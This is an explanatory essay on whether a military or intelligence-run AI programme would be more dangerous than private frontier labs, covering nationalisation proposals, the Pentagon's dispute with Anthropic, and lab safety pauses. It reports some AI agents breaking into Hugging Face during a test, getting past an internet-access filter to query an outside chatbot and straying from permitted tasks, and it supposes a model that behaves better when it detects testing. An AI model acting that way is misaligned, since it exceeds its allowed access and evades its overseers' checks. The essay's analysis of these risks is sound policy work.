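# Would an AI programme run by a military or intelligence agency be more dangerous than private frontier labs?

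## What is being compared, and how far states control AI now

A few private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2024, researchers, officials and some of the companies' executives have debated whether a government, usually the United States government, should take over that work. Most proponents would model the takeover on the Manhattan Project, the secret US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs in the Second World War. Opponents think an AI programme run by soldiers or intelligence officers would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than the companies are. No government has announced such a programme, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

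### The basic terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training a model means using huge amounts of data to adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

Several labs aim at *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. *Superintelligence* would be AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In the United States, the word now also has a different official meaning. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence"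 in their correspondence, websites and policy documents. The official term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) explains, so a government "Super Intelligence" office is an office for ordinary AI.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. If alignment fails in a system capable enough to resist correction, the result could be *loss of control*, a catastrophe in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop them.

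### Where the proposals came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that if superintelligence can produce new weapons and break existing defences, a lead of a few months over a rival could decide a war, and he found it absurd that Washington would leave superintelligence to a start-up.

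He then argues that the labs cannot keep their weights from Chinese spies without the state's help, meaning strict vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work inside secure facilities and physical protection of the data centres. He also objects to leaving a chief executive in sole charge of a superintelligence, because that person might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and the refusal of generals to follow illegal orders have long restrained American military power. And he doubts that companies under commercial pressure would all stop to fix a safety problem with a competitor close behind.

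Aschenbrenner describes his main claim, that the state will step in, as "not normative, but descriptive". This somewhat understates his position, since he also calls a government project the only sane option. But he concedes that he is not confident such a project would make the hard safety decisions competently, and he complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to organise one.

Five months later, an official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, took up the idea. All twelve commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. They proposed that Congress give the executive branch the authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense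 give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top rank in the federal system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first.

The recommendation proposes less than its famous phrase suggests. It does not name an agency to run the programme, call for the companies to merge or give up ownership, or address alignment. It also defines AGI unusually strictly, as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most people in the field would call superintelligence.

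*America's Superintelligence Project (2025)*, a study of how the United States might set up and protect a national project, credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea from Silicon Valley into the mainstream. Some people in the industry have since become more open to it, or at least come to expect it. In early 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", and that he had thought so for a long time, though it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism, which reported the remark, also quoted Alex Karp, the head of the defence-software company Palantir. Karp predicted that an industry that threatens white-collar jobs and then refuses to work with the military will be nationalised as punishment. Altman's remark shows that the idea has support outside the security establishment, but he made it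 in passing and offered no plan, and he has a large commercial interest in how Washington treats his company.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, disputes the analogy with the bomb. A bomb is a single product that a state can keep to itself. If AGI is more like a supply of intelligence that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and data, a government can protect its military secrets without controlling everyone who produces the supply. Governments already treat most military technology this way. The reply weakens the claim that a state must take over the whole industry. It answers Aschenbrenner's worry about theft less well, because a thief who copies the weights gets the general-purpose part of the technology.

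### Three choices that the Manhattan Project combined

The government owned the wartime programme, it was the only American effort of its kind, and the Army ran it in secret. A government can choose each of these features separately, though people who call for a new programme often treat them as a package.

Ownership concerns who holds the assets and appoints the managers. Here, a *nationalised programme* is a project that a government owns or directs and that builds frontier AI itself. *Centralisation* means merging several AI projects into one, whoever owns the result. Secrecy and command concern whether the work is classified and whether a defence or intelligence body runs it. These features can vary independently. A state could own an open civilian laboratory, private companies could merge with no government officials on the board, and the Pentagon could classify the work of three competing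 labs but leave them in private hands.

Mixing these up leads to bad arguments. Consider the claim that the labs would be more careful if they merged. Each now faces *race dynamics*, the pressure to spend less time on safety because a competitor may finish first. Aschenbrenner points out that Western labs may at some point want to "spend some of our lead", using part of their head start over foreign rivals to solve safety problems, and that they cannot do this unless they coordinate. A single merged project would have no domestic competitor, so it could accept the delay.

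Even if all of that is right, it gives no reason for the government to own the merged project. A joint company owned by the labs' present shareholders would be just as free of domestic competition, and a state programme that left the private labs running would add a competitor. Aschenbrenner wants the labs to merge but expects no literal nationalisation. He envisions a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, and says in a footnote that this would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. The most prominent advocate of a government project therefore supports centralisation and state direction, but supports state ownership only hesitantly.

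His argument from espionage also supports measures that are possible without a state-run programme, namely guards, vetting and help from the intelligence agencies. The government could provide these to several private labs at once, although the cost and the number of places to defend would rise with each lab.

### Which catastrophes, and on what terms

"More dangerous" can mean several things, and an arrangement that lowers one danger may raise another. Loss of control is the danger that alignment researchers discuss most. A second is war or misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to kill on a large scale, or a state attacks a rival because it fears that the rival is about to pull ahead. A third is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to take over a country or to make its existing hold on one permanent. Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive might do this. With a state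 programme, the worry is that a president, a general or the head of a spy agency might.

Tight military security can reduce one danger without reducing others. If it works, terrorists and foreign governments are less likely to obtain the model and misuse it. Security alone does not make the model aligned, and it leaves a very powerful system under the control of whoever heads a single chain of command.

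A fair comparison also has to assume that both developers build equally capable systems at about the same date. Otherwise an agency could look safe only because it was too badly managed to build anything dangerous, or reckless only because generous funding got it there early. In practice, ownership would probably affect the date, though it is hard to say in which direction. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, which would speed up development, but a state lab that drove away its best researchers could easily fall behind. An estimate of a policy's total risk has to include this effect, since a few years' delay might matter more than who is in charge.

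Competence should also be compared between actual institutions. Comparing an ideal agency with the actual OpenAI, or an ideal company with the actual Pentagon, is uninformative because the ideal one will win.

### Soft nationalisation in the United States

In December 2026 the leading American labs are still privately owned, but the state has some control over them. Cheng and Katzke, researchers at Convergence Analysis, predicted something like this in 2024. They called it *soft nationalisation*, meaning government control of private labs through contracts, equity stakes, security rules or legal compulsion, without full ownership. They listed thirteen groups of policy levers, including closer monitoring of the labs, limits on customers, cybersecurity rules, classification of research and share purchases. They argued that the US government would use these one after another as its security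 concerns grew, and would take the companies over only as a last resort.

They had practical reasons for thinking so. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI labs were closely tied to the rest of their business. A takeover would provoke enormous legal and political resistance, and American officials generally believe in private competition. The government also doesn't need to own the companies to control the particular things it wants to control, such as cyber weapons and exports to China. But these obstacles look large in ordinary times, and they might not stop officials who came to believe that superintelligence was near and would decide the balance of power.

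Events have followed their account fairly closely so far. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration has since become more involved in the labs' daily decisions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a June 2026 executive order that rejects any licensing of frontier models and instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which labs give the government access to a new model for thirty days before release. Several executives reportedly believe they are expected to take part.

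Soon afterwards the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public model from Anthropic, because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. Trump has also shown interest in the government taking equity stakes in the leading labs, as it already has in the chipmaker Intel.

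The Cairo Review describes all this as a staged escalation. The state would first demand to see what the labs are doing, then attach conditions to what they may release, and then draw them into classified work and military supply. Seizure would become a serious option only if those stages disappointed the government or a crisis intervened. This is one analyst's forecast, and the sequence could stall at any point. The Fable 5 episode did show that officials could restrict a finished product that its maker considered fit for release, and they did so before anyone had settled who had the authority to decide.

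### The intelligence chief's task force and the Pentagon's AI office

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and the former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member.

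The Force is a task force that coordinates policy, not the start of a nationalised programme, despite its name and the man in charge. Its members have 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, so the report is due around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. They are also to consider whether the law should require labs to report security breaches to the government. The published accounts mention no laboratory or budget for training models. Trump announced the Force days after the companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls at the White House, and he has promised not to stifle the companies.

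Still, the choice of chairman matters for what might come later. Intelligence agencies had already sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, which cites the Washington Post. Clayton himself emphasises speed. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," as reported by STL.News.

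The US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office from several smaller bodies in late 2021. It moved the office under its research and engineering branch in August 2025, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. The renaming did not change the office's programmes, contracts or partnerships.

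The office mostly supplies its staff with AI made by private companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform for chatbots and similar tools, with a government version of Google's Gemini. It added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, for work with sensitive but unclassified information. By then more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Anthropic is the exception among the four suppliers, having quarrelled with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on military use.

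### Does any agency train a frontier model itself?

No American agency has said that it builds its own frontier models, and the available evidence suggests that the security services buy or adapt what the labs make. The strongest example is the National Security Agency, which has long employed some of the government's best mathematicians and programmers. According to reports in June 2026, it was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the company had withheld from general release, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The agency would have had little need for Mythos if it had an equally good model of its own. Other agencies have more modest ambitions. In August 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency was still building its first agency-wide AI platform, and the FBI was testing commercial tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*.

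The published budget supports the same conclusion. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, which covers drones, unmanned ships and ground vehicles, and their software. According to MeriTalk, only $200 million of that is specifically for AI and automation. Aschenbrenner expected the leading models of 2027 and 2028 to come from computing clusters worth more than $100 billion, which is more than 500 times that $200 million. These figures exclude secret budgets, so a classified effort could exist, but it would have to hide a great many chips and a great deal of electricity.

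The Pentagon wants more computing power of its own. In January 2026 Hegseth announced plans for data centres on military land, and the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* shows that he plans to rely on private capital and partners to get them. Such sites would supply one of the main things a state programme needs, but they could equally be used to run a private lab's model such as Gemini.

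The closest thing to a large federal AI project is the Genesis Mission, which is civilian. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories own some of the world's fastest supercomputers. It aims to speed up scientific research with AI and includes training models on the government's scientific data. The state therefore already directs some specialised AI development outside the military chain of command. But the Department of Energy also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so the line between civilian and military is less clear than the word "civilian" suggests.

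### China

The Chinese state has far more ways to make a company obey than Washington has. Officials can act through Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. Because these tools work, the state has little need to own the labs, and an article in the Cairo Review prefers the term "state steering". Americans often assume that Beijing could nationalise its labs overnight, which the article considers partly true but mostly misleading.

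Tighter state control could weaken China's leading AI developers, which depend on young engineers, open exchange with researchers abroad, commercial customers and strong competition among several cities. A lab that answered mainly to bureaucrats might lose its best people and slow down, however much computing power the state gave it. Official policy partly reflects this risk. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirms the place of private firms, and planning documents emphasise pay, talent and access to computing. In military AI, by contrast, the state has final authority.

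China's labs are under tighter state control than America's but, as far as outsiders can tell, still fall short of a nationalised programme. Published laws and plans are poor evidence of what the Chinese military does in secret, so an American official deciding whether to start a government project would have to guess what it is doing.

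## What each kind of developer puts first

Most safety decisions in an AI project are about how much time to spend. Suppose that two weeks before a planned release, testers find a model taking an action it isn't allowed to take. The team can patch the fault and release on schedule, or spend three months looking for the cause. Its choice depends on who set the release date, what its leaders count as success, and who pays for the extra three months.

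In simplified form, a decision-maker accepts a delay when

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, L is the part of the loss that the decision-maker would bear, and C is what the delay costs that decision-maker.

In an invented example, a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage and three more months of work would make it 0.1 percentage points less likely, so the delay is worth $100 billion to society. Shareholders in a company worth $1 trillion can lose only that $1 trillion, so the delay is worth $1 billion to them, and they will refuse it if it costs $5 billion in sales. A government answers for the whole country and ought to count far more of the damage. But if its generals believe that waiting adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a war that would cost $50 trillion, they will put the cost of the delay at $500 billion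 and refuse it too.

So a state has more reason than a firm to fear the catastrophe, but it may also think it would lose more by waiting. Which effect is larger depends on how close officials think a rival is. The example also understates what a chief executive has to lose, since a loss of control could kill executives along with everyone else.

### From mission to deadline

An agency that exists to secure military advantage starts its planning with an estimate of what a foreign rival can do. Political leaders use the estimate to set a deadline, the head of the programme divides the work into milestones, and managers win money and promotion by meeting them. An engineer who wants three more months has to argue that a possible fault matters more than a deadline the president has approved. If the estimate is wrong, the deadline is wrong too, and the engineer probably lacks the clearance to check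 the estimate.

The agency can also delay a model more easily than a private lab can, because it has no customers to lose and Congress funds it whether or not it finishes the model this quarter. A defence secretary can order the whole programme to pause.

A firm needs to earn back the money it has already committed. Investors pay for chips and data centres because they expect revenue from models that do not exist yet, and a firm can lose customers within weeks of a competitor's release. The pressure may grow as labs sell shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its managers now answer to many more shareholders, who will watch its sales.

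Smaller failures hurt firms because business customers leave, courts award damages and staff resign. A lab can keep selling its existing model while it holds back the next one, so a short delay may do it little harm. A long delay could do more harm by letting a competitor pull ahead.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out its priorities in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He says officials must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

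Hegseth does not define "alignment". He may mean it in the AI researchers' sense, but officials also use the word for agreement between offices and policies, as he does elsewhere in the memorandum. The sentence might therefore mean only that units should not wait until everybody agrees. Even on that reading, an official who wants to hold a system back starts at a disadvantage.

The rest of the memorandum is clearer about what counts as success. Hegseth names seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including AI agents for battle planning and a scheme to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Each had six months to produce a first demonstration, and its leader reports monthly on the speed of deployment. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects their missions. The unclassified text sets no measure of accidents or model misbehaviour, though a classified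 annex might.

Hegseth also wants suppliers to get their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying them. That leaves little time to test a model on military tasks before soldiers rely on it. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wants blockers removed in areas including testing and certification, and in a speech reported by the Department of War, he called barriers in these areas "operational risks". His wording could mean either skipping tests or doing them faster.

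The memorandum is strong evidence of how the present leadership ranks speed against caution, but weaker evidence of how an agency would build AGI. Hegseth was writing for people who use commercial models, and slow adoption of a chatbot is a different problem from a misaligned superintelligence. He also says he prefers competition between small teams to central planning, so the memorandum does not set out a plan for a new Manhattan Project.

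An agency that trained its own systems would have a selfish reason to care about alignment, because an unpredictable weapon is useless to its owners. *America's Superintelligence Project* makes this argument and proposes that a national project check how well it can control its AI before deciding which capabilities to develop and when. But the study weighs this against "an imperative for speed", citing Chinese infrastructure spending of around $250 billion. So even a plan that takes control seriously lets a rival's spending influence how long the checks may last.

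### Clayton's argument for being first

Clayton, the chairman of the Super Intelligence Force, said that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that coming second would increase the dangers, particularly those from adversaries, and that being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with them, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. In a CNBC interview on 30 September, he had rejected a pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared AI with aviation, where the government promoted the industry and its safety at the same time.

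This is a reasonable position if the main danger is what a hostile state would do with better AI. Aschenbrenner points out that a lead would also allow a country to slow down safely. But Clayton does not say how big a lead would be enough. Trump told executives the same week that "we have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead" (The Straits Times, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*). If the lead is that big, the country could give up some of it to work on safety, unless officials want to preserve all of it.

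Clayton has paid some attention to accidents. The Force has told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is trying to use existing law to make the companies behave responsibly (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*). It also expects the companies to manage most of the risks themselves. Clayton can press them about safety partly because his own organisation is not trying to meet the release date, and an agency building the models would lose that independence.

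### The dispute over Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic as a supplier after it refused to give up two limits on the use of its models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the early facts, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's main model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it added a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

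That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

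When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military business, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

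Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

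In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered authorised. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under the statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

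On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

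The Pentagon replaced Claude while the legal dispute was still in court. This took some effort because, until recently, Claude had been the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* notes that by 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. In September it still expected the move of its classified work to take until October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, whose military software had included Claude, later said that the change was complete and had not hampered operations. He speaks as a contractor to the department,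 as Clubic notes in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

### Should a company set military policy?

The Pentagon's argument deserves to be taken seriously, whatever one thinks of how it treated Anthropic. Voters choose the president and Congress, who control the armed forces and write the laws that bind them, but nobody elected Amodei. A commander cannot stop mid-operation to check whether a supplier's terms of service permit the next step, and if every supplier could add its own conditions, company boards would gradually gain a say in how the country fights. Amodei accepted much of this in a public statement on 26 February, agreeing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

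The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits. This makes the department's objection to a private veto easier to understand, but its response look excessive, since the limits ruled out nothing it had planned to do. The argument about democratic control justifies buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. But the argument does not explain why a company that makes parts for fighter jets should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

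The episode is limited evidence about catastrophe, because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the use of finished models, and neither was proposing to train a system that might escape control. But one of Anthropic's two restrictions rested on its technical judgement, as the model's developer, that Claude was not ready for use in autonomous weapons and would make mistakes. The Pentagon answered that the law should be the only limit. In a nationalised programme, the people who judge whether a model is ready would work for the agency that wants to use it.

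The episode also reflects poorly on private developers as a group, because other vendors had raised no such concerns and Hegseth could therefore do without Anthropic. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, since the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average and the company's annual sales were running at $14 billion. The wider ban on contractors was the serious threat, and Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled business might cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Still, it had other customers, including in government. In October it signed a new discount agreement covering civilian federal agencies and state and local governments, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

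### The bomb scientists' objections in 1945

The scientists of the Manhattan Project had only one customer. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one, which removed the original reason for the deadline, but the Army kept going at full speed, now with Japan as the target.

In June a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department what became known as the Franck Report. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan. They predicted that other countries could build bombs within a few years, and that an unannounced attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control the weapons. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington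 but did not get to see the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four senior physicists who advised that committee, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported a few days later that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American programme and sat on Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Harry Truman. Its final version is dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, and carries 70 signatures. The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which meant through the Army. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, kept it until 1 August, when Truman was still abroad. Truman almost certainly never saw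 it, and the Army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

The scientists disagreed with one another about using the bomb. In a poll of 150 of them at Chicago that July, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15 per cent favoured whatever use was militarily most effective. Civilian leaders, rather than the general, made the decision, in a war that was killing thousands of people a day. The scientists who objected were also opposing the use of a bomb that worked as designed. A general would have more reason to listen to an alignment researcher, who would be warning that the system might not work as designed.

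The Manhattan Project is still a useful comparison for the position of people who object. Szilard could reach the president only through the officers whose plan he opposed, and secrecy rules prevented him from appealing to the public. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse, sue, and sell Claude to others. An ordinary employee of a private lab is somewhere in between. She can't overrule her chief executive, just as Szilard couldn't overrule Groves, but she can resign and take her skills to a competitor.

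### Can the companies stop?

The companies' own record in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change took effect on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. The timing may be a coincidence, but Anthropic weakened its promise about how it would develop its models in the same week that it held firm about how the military could use them.

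One argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops while the others carry on, someone less careful may release the same dangerous model a few months later. But every lab can reason this way about every other lab. A promise to stop only when comfortably ahead is least likely to apply in a close race, when labs have the strongest motive to cut corners.

OpenAI has paused some of its training more than once. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, it paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant for deployment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September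 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI shut down that run. By 25 September it had said that it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stop running them with access to tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. It gave no date for resuming. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks it was permitted to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal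 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic took smaller steps in August, halting outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These episodes show that a company under commercial pressure can stop. OpenAI gave up revenue by shelving a nearly finished model, apparently because of test results and before that model had harmed the public. But the pauses with a known length lasted weeks, and the companies themselves decided when they had done enough to resume. OpenAI's training pauses also came after its agents had misbehaved. A hard alignment problem might take a year or more to solve, and no frontier lab has shown that it would wait that long while a competitor kept training.

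Amodei seems to agree that the labs need help with this. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment and agreed about the need to slow down, according to ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. An outside evaluator can advise a lab to stop, but that is of limited use if the lab will stop only when its rivals do.

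No comparable public record exists for a military developer, because no agency is known to have trained a frontier model. Hegseth's memorandum suggests a pause would be difficult under his leadership. A different secretary whose programme had a comfortable lead might find pausing easier than Altman does.

### Is profit the greater danger?

Some people want the state to build AI because they distrust companies more than they distrust governments. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), for example, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that companies shape their models around what makes money, and that the public has no vote on those choices and sees little of them. Schneier and Sanders want governments to fund and build models in the open, as a public option that companies would have to compete with.

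Applied to catastrophic risk, the argument is that owners receive the profits from a fast release while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. This externality is why shareholders in the invented example refuse a delay that would be worth far more to society than it would cost them. Competition to release first makes the problem worse. OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-seeking arm in 2019, largely because it could not otherwise raise enough money for computing power.

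The events of 2026 only partly support this. If profit were the whole explanation, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Profit is also hard to separate from rivalry. Anthropic tied its new policy to its lead over competitors, but a non-profit lab that thought its rivals were careless might have written the same clause. The Pentagon earns no profit, yet its leaders still made speed the main test of success. Without shareholders, officials have one fewer reason to hurry, but they still fear losing to a rival, perhaps more than companies do, since they tend to describe losing as a matter of national survival.

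The best-known proposals for a government project, from Aschenbrenner and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, would keep private companies involved, so shareholders would remain. Those companies would still gain from delivering early, and their customer, the government, would be in a hurry too.

Schneier and Sanders want openness and public accountability, and a classified programme would have to give up both. Their argument supports a civilian laboratory that publishes its work much more than it supports one run by the Army.

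## How secrecy affects the discovery of errors

Secrecy makes people less likely to notice a fault, and an engineer can't ask for three more months to investigate a fault nobody has noticed. *Classification* legally restricts information to people with a security clearance, and *compartmentalisation* gives each of those people only the information they need for their own task. Officials use both to keep information from rivals, but they also exclude people who might have spotted a mistake.

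Frontier labs keep secrets too, through non-disclosure agreements and restricted teams. An employee who reveals them may lose her job or face a lawsuit, while someone who leaks classified information can go to prison.

### How a fault goes unnoticed

An engineer might find that a model behaves better in tests than at other times, apparently because it can tell when it is being tested. At an open laboratory she could publish the result, and a university group could repeat the experiment on the same model. In a classified programme, no outside group has access to the model. She can tell her supervisor, but the team that designs the safety tests may work in another compartment and keep trusting results she knows are unreliable. Her warning will reach that team only if someone knows enough about both teams' work to see why it matters, and compartmentalisation means few people do.

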